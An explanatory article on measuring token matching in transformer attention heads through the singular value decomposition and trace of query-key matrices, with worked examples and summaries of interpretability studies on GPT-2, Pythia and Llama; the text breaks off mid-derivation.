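# Measuring token matching in attention heads from the singular value decomposition of query-key matrices

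## Query-key matrices and token matching

A query-key matrix is a table of learned numbers, called weights, inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer has many attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. Each head has its own query-key matrix, which determines how strongly the head draws on one token when it updates another. Some heads favour tokens that resemble the one they are updating, such as an earlier occurrence of the same word. That preference comes at least partly from the weights, so researchers can look for it there, for example by using singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into pairs of directions with a strength for each pair.

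### Tokens and the running vector

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. (In vision transformers, the tokens are patches of an image.) The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of d learned numbers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a standard test case, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and embeddings of d = 768 numbers.

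The embedding is the starting value of a running vector at that token's position. Each layer takes the running vectors as input and adds its output to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as the channel through which all layers pass information to one another. Attention layers move information between positions, while the layers between them, called multi-layer perceptrons, process each position separately.

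A head in the first layer therefore compares vectors that are little more than embeddings plus some information about position. By the tenth layer, nine layers have added context, so two occurrences of the same word may have quite different vectors.

### Inside one attention head

Let x be the running vector of a token, and y the running vector of a token it could read from. The head multiplies x by a learned matrix W_Q to get a query, and y by a second learned matrix W_K to get a key. Both matrices have d_head rows and d columns, so queries and keys have far fewer entries than the running vectors. In GPT-2 small, they have 64 entries instead of 768.

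The head computes the attention score of a pair of tokens as the dot product of the query and key, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. The score is large when the query and key point in the same direction and negative when they point in opposite directions.

A function called the softmax then turns scores into attention weights, which are positive shares that add up to 1. GPT-2 first divides each score by the square root of d_head (here 8) and rules out later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity, a step known as the causal mask. If s_ij is the score that the token at position i gives position j, the attention weight is

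a_ij = exp(s_ij / √d_head) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / √d_head)

where the sum runs over all positions k up to and including i. Suppose three positions score 16, 8 and 0. Division by 8 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

A high score gives a position a high weight only if the other positions score lower. Adding the same number to all of a query token's scores doesn't change its weights. Scores can therefore be compared across keys for one query, but not straightforwardly between queries, and Elhage and colleagues see no clearly right way to normalise them.

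The head then multiplies each token's running vector by a third matrix, W_V, and averages the results using the attention weights. It multiplies this average by a fourth matrix, W_O, and adds the result to the running vector of the token it is updating. Elhage and colleagues split the head into a query-key part, which determines which tokens information comes from, and an output-value part, the product W_O W_V, which determines what the head writes when it attends to those tokens.

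They justify studying the two separately with a thought experiment. They imagine running an attention-only model once, recording all its attention weights, and then running it again with those weights frozen. The output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, because computing the attention weights is the only nonlinear step in such a model.

### Why only the product matters

Written out in full, the attention score is (W_Q x)^T (W_K y), where the raised T stands for the transpose: it turns a column into a row, or swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. This equals x^T W_Q^T W_K y. The two weight matrices enter the score only through their product,

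W_QK = W_Q^T W_K

so the score of x attending to y is x^T W_QK y. The left side is the query and the right side is the key.

Doubling every entry of W_Q and halving every entry of W_K doesn't change how the head behaves. Neither does mixing the 64 query dimensions in any invertible way and undoing the mixing on the key side. A single query or key dimension therefore has no fixed meaning, but W_QK stays the same under all such changes.

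In GPT-2 small, W_QK is a 768 by 768 matrix with nearly 590,000 entries. Its rank, the number of independent directions it can respond to, is at most 64 because the queries and keys have length 64. On each side, at least 704 of the 768 dimensions therefore have no influence on the score. This allows heads in the same layer to use largely separate parts of the running vector.

Papers differ in how they write the query-key matrix. *SVD-Attention* (2026) treats tokens as rows and writes the product as W_q W_k^T, which keeps the query on the left. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) uses W_K^T W_Q, which puts the key on the left. This second form is the transpose of W_QK, so its left directions belong to keys and its right directions to queries.

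The clean formula also leaves out a few things that real models contain:

- Many models add constant terms (biases) to queries and keys. One can absorb these into the matrix by giving every running vector an extra entry that always equals 1.
- Layer normalisation rescales the running vector before the head receives it. Most of this operation folds into the weights, but the rescaling factor differs from token to token.
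- Many recent models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position. As Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, point out, the score then reflects positional information that the running vectors do not contain.

GPT-2 small has no rotary encoding, which is one reason why it makes a convenient test case.

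### Four pieces of matrix algebra

To define the tools, let M be the 2 by 2 matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), and treat it as the query-key matrix of a toy head whose running vectors have two entries.

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms, M = s_1 u_1 v_1^T + s_2 u_2 v_2^T. The vectors u_1 and u_2 have length 1 and stand at right angles to each other, and so do v_1 and v_2. The singular values s_1 and s_2 are never negative. For this M:

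| | strength s | left vector u (query side) | right vector v (key side) |
|---|---|---|---|
| first term | 6.71 | (0.32, 0.95) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| second term | 2.24 | (0.95, −0.32) | (0.71, −0.71) |

The score of x attending to y becomes the sum over k of s_k (x · u_k)(v_k · y). Each term multiplies how much of u_k the query token contains by how much of v_k the key token contains, and scales the result by s_k. These terms are called singular modes, and a GPT-2 small head has at most 64 with a strength s_k above zero. In the example, u_1 and v_1 are similar but not equal, while in a real head they can be anything from identical to opposite.

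An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. M sends (0, 1) to (0, 5) and (1, −2) to (3, −6), so its eigenvalues are 5 and 3. If an eigenvalue is real and positive, its eigenvector gets a positive score when placed on both the query side and the key side. Eigenvalues can also be negative or complex, and eigenvectors need not be perpendicular (these two are not).

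The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, here 3 + 5 = 8. It equals the sum of the eigenvalues. Reversing the order of multiplication doesn't change the trace, so W_Q^T W_K has the same trace as W_K W_Q^T, which is only 64 by 64 in GPT-2 small and much quicker to work with.

The symmetric part of M, which is half the sum of M and its transpose, has rows (3, 2) and (2, 5). It alone determines how a vector scores against itself. For the vector (1, 1), both M and its symmetric part give 12. Subtracting the symmetric part from M leaves a matrix with rows (0, −2) and (2, 0), which gives every vector a self-score of zero but can change scores between different tokens. With a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), a attending to b scores 0 under M, while b attending to a scores 4. The symmetric part alone would give 2 in both directions.

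A matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive can still give some vectors a negative score with themselves. The matrix with rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) has 1 as its only eigenvalue and a trace of 2, yet the vector (1, −1) scores −2 with itself. Elhage and colleagues raise the same difficulty for output-value matrices, where they use positive eigenvalues as a sign that a head copies tokens. They treat such eigenvalues as strong evidence, but not proof, of copying "on average".

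### What counts as a match

Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". A head that attends from the second "Aunt" back to the first is doing same-token matching. If the text had mentioned an uncle instead, a head that attended from "Aunt" to "uncle" would be doing semantic matching, which pairs different tokens with related meanings.

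A single model can do both kinds of matching in different heads. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, studied models that take in a search query and a document together and estimate how relevant the document is. In the early to middle layers, they found heads that match occurrences of the same token, which they call "syntactic" matching although it doesn't involve grammar. In the last layers, they found heads that match tokens with similar meaning in context. This fits with the running vector containing more context for heads to compare in late layers.

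Many heads do not match tokens. In the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that attended from "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it paired a "first name" signal on the query side with a "title preceding name" signal on the key side. Because these signals differ, a head that pairs them needs a query direction different from its key direction. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) allows separate sets of features for the two sides because query-key matrices are not symmetric in general.

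A head can also do more than one thing. When Kamath and colleagues changed the name to "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended the prompt on "Aunt Mary", they found two independent contributions to the same attention scores. In the first, "Mary" on the query side interacted with "token after Mary" on the key side. In the second, which is the only match in the plain sense, "name of an aunt or uncle" interacted with itself.

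Three types of head come up constantly in this literature.

A duplicate-token head attends from a token to an earlier occurrence of the same token. In the example, it links the second "Aunt" to the first.

A previous-token head attends from each token to the one directly before it, whatever that token is. In "Aunt Sally", it adds information to the running vector at "Sally" that the preceding token was "Aunt".

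An induction head attends from a token to the one that followed its earlier occurrence, and raises the probability that the same token will come next. In "Aunt Sally ... Aunt", the head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" because a previous-token head has already added information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally".

Induction heads make matching harder to detect from W_QK alone. When an induction head matches the token "Aunt", the query contains the token in its ordinary form, while the key contains the form written by the previous-token head. According to Elhage and colleagues, the matrix that has to match a token with itself is therefore W_QK multiplied by the output-value matrix of the previous-token head. They found that this combined matrix had mostly positive eigenvalues in their two-layer model. An induction head's W_QK could look quite unlike a matching matrix even though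 the head matches tokens.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, scored all 144 heads of GPT-2 small for duplicate-token and induction behaviour. They drew 100 random tokens, repeated the sequence once, and averaged each head's attention weights over 128 such inputs. Only two heads had high duplicate-token scores, at 0.70 and 0.66, and the third-highest score was 0.13. Five heads scored above 0.84 for induction.

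They also measured how much each head attends to the token's own position, as an identity head does. The strongest duplicate-token head, head 5 in layer 0, also scored 0.64 on this measure. This is roughly what one would expect from a head that compares tokens for similarity, since the first time a token occurs, the only identical token in view is itself. A matrix that gives similar tokens high scores does not distinguish the token itself from another occurrence of it, but same-token matching in the strict sense requires another occurrence.

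### Reading a head from its weights

The results of tests like these depend on the inputs. Random repeated tokens reveal duplication and induction but little about kinship terms or grammar, and Kamath and colleagues caution that their labels describe what a head does on the prompt tested and may not hold more broadly. Analyzing W_QK requires no prompts, so two researchers with the same model get the same result, and it covers every head at once. For example, *Autonomy-of-Heads* uses the singular values of frozen query-key matrices to separate heads that search the whole context from heads that mostly attend to the first and most recent tokens.

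The weights do not show which inputs occur. W_QK assigns a score to every possible pair of vectors, including pairs that no text produces, and a strong singular mode may point in a direction that vectors in the running model rarely take. *SVD-Attention* starts from this possibility and proposes removing modes that are inactive on real data.

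## The singular vectors of a query-key matrix

The attention score of a token pair is a sum with one term for each singular mode:

x^T W_QK y = Σ_k s_k (x · u_k)(v_k · y)

A mode raises the score if its two dot products have the same sign, and lowers it if they have opposite signs.

Suppose that x is u_k. The other query directions are orthogonal to u_k, so their terms vanish and the score is s_k (v_k · y). Among key vectors of length 1, v_k gets the highest score. The alignment score measures matching by the similarity of u_k and v_k.

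In the toy matrix M, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the two modes contribute as follows to the scores between a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1):

| | first mode | second mode | attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a attending to b | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| b attending to a | 4.5 | −0.5 | 4 |

When a attends to b, both modes respond to the pair, but their contributions cancel. The modes can therefore be active even when the score is zero.

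### Why the modes are well defined

Unlike single query or key dimensions, the modes stay the same when one mixes the dimensions inside a head. For GPT-2 small, let A be any invertible 64 by 64 matrix, and replace W_Q with A W_Q and W_K with (A^-1)^T W_K. Every query q becomes Aq, and every key k becomes (A^-1)^T k. The new query-key matrix is

(A W_Q)^T (A^-1)^T W_K = W_Q^T A^T (A^-1)^T W_K = W_Q^T W_K

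because A^T (A^-1)^T is the identity matrix. W_QK stays the same, and so do its modes. The singular vectors of W_Q alone are less stable. They depend on W_Q^T W_Q, which turns into W_Q^T A^T A W_Q under the same change.

The decomposition doesn't determine the individual signs of u_k and v_k. Negating both leaves the mode's term unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel, but negating only one reverses the term. The dot product u_k · v_k therefore has a definite sign even though neither vector does. Each mode responds to pairs with x along u_k and y along v_k, and also to pairs with x along −u_k and y along −v_k.

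Ties between singular values allow more freedom in the choice of singular vectors. If two modes have the same strength, one can rotate their query directions within the plane they span, and rotate their key directions in the same way, without changing W_QK. The sum of the two dot products u_k · v_k also stays the same, but the individual vectors are arbitrary. Exact ties are unlikely in trained weights, but near ties are a more practical concern because a tiny change to the weights can then rotate the singular vectors by a large angle.

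The modes also depend on which matrix one decomposes. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, include GPT-2 small's biases, which makes the matrix 769 by 769 but leaves its rank at 64 or less. They also fold most of layer normalisation into the weights. This multiplies each entry of the running vector by its own learned factor, which changes the angles between directions, so skipping it gives somewhat different modes for the same head.

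Rotary position encoding gives a head a separate query-key matrix for every distance between the two tokens. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* uses the matrix for distance zero, which is the ordinary W_QK.

### Computing the modes cheaply

Decomposing a 768 by 768 matrix directly is wasteful when at most 64 of its singular values are above zero. The following steps give the same modes from a 64 by 64 matrix:

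1. Write W_Q^T as Q_1 R_1, where Q_1 is 768 by 64 and R_1 is 64 by 64. The columns of Q_1 have length 1 and stand at right angles to each other. Standard software does this with a QR decomposition.
2. Write W_K^T as Q_2 R_2 in the same way.
3. Compute the 64 by 64 matrix C = R_1 R_2^T. The full query-key matrix is then Q_1 C Q_2^T, although there is no need to compute it.
4. Apply singular value decomposition to C. This gives the strengths s_k and pairs of short vectors a_k and b_k with 64 entries each.
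5. Compute u_k = Q_1 a_k and v_k = Q_2 b_k.

Multiplying by Q_1 or Q_2 preserves lengths and angles, so the resulting vectors form a valid singular value decomposition, and C has the same strengths as W_QK.

The direct method takes on the order of d³ operations, and the short one takes about 2 d d_head². Ignoring constant factors, the short method takes about 70 times fewer operations in GPT-2 small. It takes about 8,000 times fewer in Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with running vectors of 16,384 entries and heads of 128 dimensions.

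### How many modes a score needs

Any matrix can be decomposed this way, even a random one, so the existence of modes isn't evidence that they are meaningful. Franco and Crovella looked for evidence in how GPT-2 small uses them. They gave the model unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store and John then hands someone a drink, so the missing last word should be "Mary". Researchers had already identified many of the heads involved in this task.

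The method splits the 64 terms of each token pair's attention score into signal and noise. The noise is the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less, and the signal is the rest. For example, if the terms are 9, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the last four add up to −1 and are the noise. The signal is 9 and 6, which add up to 15, close to the full score of 14.

Franco and Crovella ran 256 prompts and applied this rule each time a head "fired", meaning that it gave more than half of its attention weight to one token. They left out attention to the first token, where heads tend to put their weight when they are not adding anything useful to the output. The signal usually had 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three.

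In one example, head 8,6 (head 6 in layer 8) gave a pair a score of 28.1, which led to an attention weight of about 0.83. Around six modes supplied nearly all of that score, and the head used the same six consistently across prompts. Other heads used very different numbers of modes:

| head | role in the task | modes used when firing |
|---|---|---|
| 4,11 | attends to the previous token | mainly one |
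| 8,6 | reduces later attention to the repeated name | about six |
| 9,9 | attends to the correct name and copies it | a larger set, with 12 that recur often |
| 3,0 | attends to duplicates of the same token | a broad set |

The contrast between heads 4,11 and 3,0 is relevant to token matching. A head may need only one positional signal to recognise the previous token, but, as Franco and Crovella point out, it must compare tokens across most of the dimensions in which they differ to recognise an identical one. A single mode is therefore unlikely to reveal the matching in a duplicate-token head.

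They also checked whether the recurring modes of head 9,9 carry recognisable information by measuring how much of each token's running vector lay along the 12 key directions. This measure cleanly separated names from other tokens.

To test for a causal effect, they removed from an earlier head's output only the part that lay along the modes used by a later head. For almost all the connections they tested, this weakened GPT-2's preference for the correct name, and doubling that part instead strengthened it. The edits generally changed the length of the running vector by less than 1%. However, some edits to the input of head 9,6 improved the model's answers even though they lowered the head's attention scores, possibly because other heads compensated.

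Small signal sets also appeared on 256 unrelated text snippets from the Pile, a large text collection, so they are not specific to the name task. But the rule always keeps the largest positive terms, and some concentration might appear with any set of perpendicular directions.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* provides the missing control for the size of the singular values, using Pythia-160M, a small language model with saved checkpoints from throughout its training. Since the softmax responds to differences between scores, the researchers decomposed each key's score minus the average score of the other keys. In the heads they examined, one to four modes typically accounted for this difference after training. When they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values the same, the difference was no longer concentrated in a few modes. A few large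 singular values therefore can't explain the result, which depends on the particular directions of the singular vectors.

The biggest contributions often came from modes with some of the smallest singular values. A mode's contribution to a score depends on both its singular value and how far the running vectors point along its directions.

### When singular vectors align with features

One explanation for this concentration is that modes line up with features, which are directions in the running vector that represent properties, such as being a first name. If a head pairs one query feature with one key feature, and a mode lines up with both, that mode should supply most of the score.

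Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real model, so a toy model with directly observable features supplements the Pythia test. Each toy token is a sum of features with random strengths. Training rewards the model for recovering those strengths from the token, and rewards a single attention head for attending to a key token when chosen features are present in both the query and key tokens. The features and the query-key matrix change together during training.

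With 20 features in 10 dimensions and no attention head, the features settled into ten pairs of opposite directions. The researchers then added a head that should attend when feature w_0 was in the query token and w_1 was in the key token. After training, W_QK had one large singular value. The corresponding query direction lined up with w_0 and the key direction with w_1, and these two features had become orthogonal to all the others.

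Singular vectors are always perpendicular to each other, so several features can each match a different singular vector only if the features are also close to perpendicular. In the toy model, training makes the relevant features nearly perpendicular because overlapping features are harder to recover.

A larger run had 100 features in 50 dimensions, with 20 feature pairs for the head to detect. All 40 relevant features aligned with singular vectors, and the pairs that should receive more attention had larger singular values. In a smaller run with four pairs, the pairs aligned one at a time, starting with the one that mattered most for attention. Features also aligned with singular vectors when the head used rotary position encoding, even for a pair whose target score depended on the distance between tokens.

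They support these experiments with a theorem about one feature pair, x_1 on the query side and y_1 on the key side. Under their assumptions, the best possible W_QK has a single mode, and its query direction is proportional to

G^-1 x_1, where G = Σ_i x_i x_i^T

The sum runs over all query-side features, and the key direction follows the same formula with key-side features. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, G is a multiple of the identity matrix and the query direction is exactly x_1.

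The proof assumes a target head that already has these directions and shows that training recovers it uniquely. This establishes that the softmax and the training objective don't distort the solution, but it doesn't derive the formula, which comes from how the researchers define a good detector.

### Labelling modes automatically

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, investigated what the modes of a real model respond to. They took the three strongest modes of each of the 512 heads in Llama 3.2-1B, a small Meta language model, and measured how strongly each singular vector responded across 5 million tokens of text. Because of the sign ambiguity, they treated each vector and its opposite as separate directions.

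A language model wrote a short description of each direction from the 16 examples with the strongest responses. The researchers then tested how well the description predicted activation on 28 new examples, eight that activated the direction and 20 random ones. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted activations that are correct with the share of activating examples that are correctly predicted. A perfect description scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.143.

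| mode | query side | key side | F1 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| layer 11, head 25, second mode | festivals, especially Christmas | months, holidays and seasonal events | 0.96 and 1.00 |
| layer 6, head 29, third mode | possessive pronouns and references to people | the word "he" | 0.93 and 1.00 |
| layer 2, head 11, first mode | years and numbers | "pre" and "post" | 0.96 and 1.00 |

The festival mode looks like semantic matching, because its two sides have related meanings. The mode that pairs years with "pre" and "post" connects words that occur together but don't resemble each other. A single head can contain unrelated modes. For example, the head with the festival mode has others that Cho and colleagues describe as "position localization".

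The high F1 scores are not good evidence that the modes are meaningful, and Cho and colleagues don't treat them as such. They cite research showing that the same labelling method produces plausible descriptions of random directions. Many singular vectors also scored zero, perhaps because they capture something too abstract for a description based on individual words.

Cho and colleagues rely more on ablations, in which they set one singular value to zero and recompute the attention scores. Removing the festival head's second mode lowered its scores for the link between "pumpkin" and an earlier mention of Halloween. But removing a mode from one head changes a score by exactly that mode's term, s_k (x · u_k)(v_k · y), which one can calculate without the ablation. The result confirms that the mode contributes to these scores, but doesn't establish that "festivals" is the right description. The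 published examples also cover only a few heads.

### Why a mode may not be a feature

Singular value decomposition always returns perpendicular directions, whether or not the model's features are perpendicular. It also uses only the weights, which don't directly show how often features occur or how they overlap in real text. A singular vector could therefore help compute attention without being a feature.

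The formula G^-1 x_1 shows how this can happen. Suppose a head should respond to the feature x_1 = (1, 0) but ignore x_2 = (0.6, 0.8). If its query direction were x_1, then x_2 would produce a response of 0.6. The formula instead gives the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to x_2. This direction detects x_1 better but points 37 degrees away from it, so anyone who took the singular vector to be the feature would get the wrong direction.

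*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* estimates how serious this problem is in GPT-2 small. As stand-ins for the true features, it uses directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break running vectors down into a large dictionary of directions. It measures how unevenly these directions are spread, on a scale where zero means perfectly even, and finds values from about 10 to 55, depending on the layer. The paper's theorem on approximate alignment requires a value below 0.5, so it gives no guarantee for GPT-2 small.

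They then ran a toy experiment with fixed features and comparable unevenness. The average cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1) between a feature and the closest singular vector stayed above 0.75. But the toy model had only ten dimensions, where even a random direction has an average similarity of about 0.6 with the closest of ten perpendicular vectors, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The experiment also stretched the features along only one direction, while real features may be uneven in more complicated ways.

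A head may also need to detect more feature pairs than it has dimensions. When the researchers created this situation in the toy model, the least important pairs all shared the weakest mode, and the head could no longer distinguish them. Most of the other modes still corresponded to one pair each. Whether modes in real heads match feature pairs this closely is unknown.

These problems affect the labels given to the modes, but not the mode-by-mode expansion, which is exact for any W_QK. It is safe to say that a mode supplied most of a score, but much less safe to say that its directions are the model's own representations of "festival" or "first name".

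### Contrastive covariance

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from data instead. The researcher chooses a feature and collects queries together with two sets of keys. Keys in the positive set share the query's value of the feature, and keys in the negative set have a different value. Everything else should be the same on average. The method then compares how queries and keys vary together in the two sets:

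ΔC = E[q k^T | match] − E[q k^T | no match]

Here E is the average over many examples. Each q k^T is a d_head by d_head matrix containing the product of every query entry with every key entry.

A simple case shows why the subtraction works. Let a feature take the value z = 1 or z = −1 and add z·a to the query and z·b to the key. The feature contributes a b^T to the average when the values match and −a b^T when they differ. Other features contribute equally to both averages, so subtracting cancels them and leaves ΔC = 2 a b^T. Singular value decomposition of ΔC then recovers the directions of a and b. More complicated features need more than one pair of directions, and Lee and colleagues estimate the number by counting how many singular values account for 99% of the sum of their squares.

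This method lacks some of the basis invariance of W_QK. Mixing the query dimensions with an invertible matrix A and undoing the mixing on the key side leaves W_QK unchanged but turns ΔC into A ΔC A^-1. The rank of ΔC stays the same, but its singular values and vectors can change, and so can the estimate based on the 99% threshold.

Lee and colleagues first trained single attention heads on an artificial task with two hidden variables. The method found the correct number of dimensions for both variables when the head had enough room for them. Otherwise, the head represented the variables in shared dimensions and the estimates were wrong. In heads with enough room, swapping two keys' components in the recovered dimensions moved all of the attention from one token to the other. Swapping the same number of random dimensions had a much smaller effect.

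They then studied Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct, a model from Alibaba. Some heads in these models select items of a requested category, such as the fruits in a mixed list. In Llama, ΔC had rank 1 for each of five categories, so one pair of directions was enough for "fruit" and another for "animal". Queries and keys for the same category also formed matching clusters. Swapping components in the resulting five-dimensional space moved some but not all of the attention from an item in one category to an item in another, so something outside those five dimensions also affected the scores.

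Another experiment used prompts that place objects in labelled boxes and ask, for example, which box the jam is in. A model can find the answer by the object's position in the list or by its identity. In Llama, the position signal usually took up two or three dimensions, and the identity signal nine or ten. Swapping both signals moved most of the attention to a different box. The larger number for identity is consistent with the broad set of modes in GPT-2's duplicate-token head, although the tasks and models differ.

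The method can also divide individual attention scores into parts. Lee and colleagues split the query into a position component, an identity component and a remainder, and multiplied each by the keys. In their example, identity contributed more than position, and the remainder's contribution was the part of each score that neither feature explained. If the two feature spaces overlap, the shared part counts towards whichever feature the researcher removes first.

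Directions from contrastive covariance have a clearer meaning than those from singular value decomposition of W_QK because the researcher defines the feature in advance, but this also means the method can't find features that nobody thought to test. The chosen feature may also combine several components that the model represents separately. In the artificial task, heads with enough capacity split each hidden variable, which the researchers had defined as one feature, into several independent components.

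## The alignment score

Measuring how similar a mode's two directions, u_k and v_k, are requires only the weights, whereas working out what the mode responds to requires a large collection of text or images. If u_k and v_k point the same way, the mode gives a high score to two tokens that both lie along that direction. Two published methods combine the dot products u_k · v_k into one number per head.

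### Two published forms

Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders*, a short forerunner of their 2026 study of document-ranking models, multiply each dot product by the strength of its mode and add up the results:

alignment score = Σ_k s_k (u_k · v_k)

Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, use a weighted average instead:

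normalised alignment = Σ_k s_k (u_k · v_k) / Σ_k s_k

Because u_k and v_k have length 1, their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. Pan and colleagues interpret a cosine of 1 as attention to the token itself, 0 as attention to orthogonal tokens, and a negative value as attention to opposite tokens. This interpretation is accurate for a single mode and a token that lies along that mode's query direction. A head combines dozens of modes, so an average near zero can have several causes.

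The weighting is based on the assumption that stronger modes have more influence on the attention scores, but in the Pythia heads discussed above, some of the largest contributions came from modes with very small singular values.

### Why both forms are traces

The diagonal entries of the matrix u v^T are the products u_i v_i, so its trace is the dot product u · v. The trace of a sum is the sum of the traces, which gives

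trace(W_QK) = Σ_k s_k trace(u_k v_k^T) = Σ_k s_k (u_k · v_k)

The alignment score is therefore the trace of the query-key matrix, and computing it doesn't require singular value decomposition. It doesn't even require W_QK, because

trace(W_Q^T W_K) = Σ_ij (W_Q)_ij (W_K)_ij

One can multiply the two weight matrices entry by entry and add up the products. For a GPT-2 small head, this takes 49,152 multiplications.

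Normalised alignment is the trace divided by the sum of the singular values. This sum can be computed without the singular vectors, because the squares of the nonzero singular values are the eigenvalues of (W_Q W_Q^T)(W_K W_K^T), which is only 64 by 64 in GPT-2 small.

Each dot product lies between −1 and 1, so their weighted average does too. The score is 1 only if u_k = v_k for every mode with nonzero strength, and −1 only if u_k = −v_k for all of them. Transposing W_QK changes neither the trace nor the singular values, so the score is the same in papers that put the key on the left.

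### Four small examples

Let W be the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (0, 1). Its trace is 3 + 1 = 4. For a 2 by 2 matrix, one can find the sum of the singular values from

(s_1 + s_2)² = s_1² + s_2² + 2 s_1 s_2

The sum of the squared singular values equals the sum of the squared entries, which is 9 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 11. The product s_1 s_2 equals the absolute value of the determinant, which is 3. Therefore (s_1 + s_2)² = 11 + 2 × 3 = 17, and the singular values add up to √17, or about 4.12. The normalised alignment is 4/√17 ≈ 0.97.

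The full decomposition gives the same result:

| | strength s | query direction u | key direction v | u · v | s (u · v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first mode | 3.180 | (0.994, 0.109) | (0.938, 0.347) | 0.970 | 3.085 |
| second mode | 0.943 | (−0.109, 0.994) | (−0.347, 0.938) | 0.970 | 0.915 |

The contributions add up to 4. In both modes, the query and key directions are 14 degrees apart. The cosine is the same in both modes of any 2 by 2 matrix with a positive determinant, but in larger matrices it generally differs from mode to mode.

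Three other matrices show the extremes and the midpoint of the scale:

| matrix | trace | sum of singular values | normalised alignment | key direction with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 4 | 4.12 | 0.97 | usually close to the query token |
| identity | 2 | 2 | 1 | same as the query token |
| negative identity | −2 | 2 | −1 | opposite to the query token |
| 90-degree rotation | 0 | 2 | 0 | at right angles to the query token |

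The rotation with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) gives every vector a score of zero with itself, so a head with this matrix would always give some other vector a higher score.

### Alignment and the size of the weights

The alignment score equals the normalised alignment multiplied by the sum of the singular values, so it depends on both the similarity of the directions and the size of the weights. A head with a normalised alignment of 0.8 and singular values that add up to 25 has an alignment score of 20, as does a head with a normalised alignment of 0.1 and singular values that add up to 200. Tripling every entry of W_Q triples the alignment score but leaves the normalised alignment unchanged.

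The size of a head's weights affects its behaviour, because larger differences between attention scores make the softmax concentrate on fewer tokens. The raw form of the alignment score therefore helps estimate how much a match raises a token's attention score. But it is a poor measure of whether a head specialises in matching, since a head with large weights can have a large trace even if its query and key directions are only weakly aligned.

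The learned factors in layer normalisation cause a further problem, because doubling all of them and halving W_Q and W_K leaves the head's scores unchanged but divides the trace by four. Normalised alignment doesn't depend on a common factor, but it is still affected by differences between the factors for different entries.

Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, avoids this by folding the factors into the weights first. Standard layer normalisation also subtracts the average of the running vector's entries, so Li removes the part of the matrix that responds to that average. This changes the trace to

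trace(W_QK) − (sum of all entries of W_QK) / d

Here W_QK already includes the learned factors. Without this step, the trace includes a direction that never reaches the head.

### What the separate modes still add

The trace does not show how alignment is distributed across modes. The 3 by 3 diagonal matrix with entries 3, −2 and −1 has singular values 3, 2 and 1, with corresponding cosines 1, −1 and −1. The contributions cancel, so the trace is zero. The matrix with rows (0, 3, 0), (0, 0, 2) and (1, 0, 0) has the same singular values and the same trace, but each of its query directions is at right angles to the corresponding key direction.

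With the diagonal matrix, tokens along the first axis would attend to similar tokens, and tokens along the other two axes would avoid similar tokens. With the second matrix, tokens along any of the three axes would have a score of zero with themselves. Only the individual cosines show that the first head does any matching.

When singular values are equal, the individual cosines between left and right singular vectors depend on which decomposition is used. For the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1, one valid decomposition gives cosines of 1 and −1, and another gives 0 for both.

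Researchers can also edit part of a head by changing individual modes. In *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation*, Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026) weakened the strongest modes in the middle layers of models that describe images, so that the models would mention fewer objects that weren't there. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, weakening the top three modes of each head lowered a hallucination score from 31.4 to 28.6, while weakening three random modes left it at 31.3. The score improved by only 0.6 and 0.3 points in two other models, and the researchers had done their full search for good settings on Qwen.

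Tiwari and colleagues also edited the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of the matrix separately. In Qwen, weakening the strongest directions of the symmetric part lowered the score to 29.5, but the equivalent edit to the antisymmetric part raised it slightly, to 31.6. The trace depends only on the symmetric part, but it doesn't show which directions within that part to edit.

### What the score estimates

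The trace can be interpreted directly in terms of attention scores. Let x be the running vector of a randomly chosen token, with mean μ and covariance matrix C. The diagonal of C contains the variance of each entry of x, and the off-diagonal values measure how pairs of entries of x vary together. Let y be an independent vector from the same distribution.

The score x^T W_QK x is a single number, so it equals its own trace. Reordering the product inside the trace gives trace(W_QK x x^T). On average,

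E[x^T W_QK x] = trace(W_QK C) + μ^T W_QK μ

For the independent vector, only the means remain:

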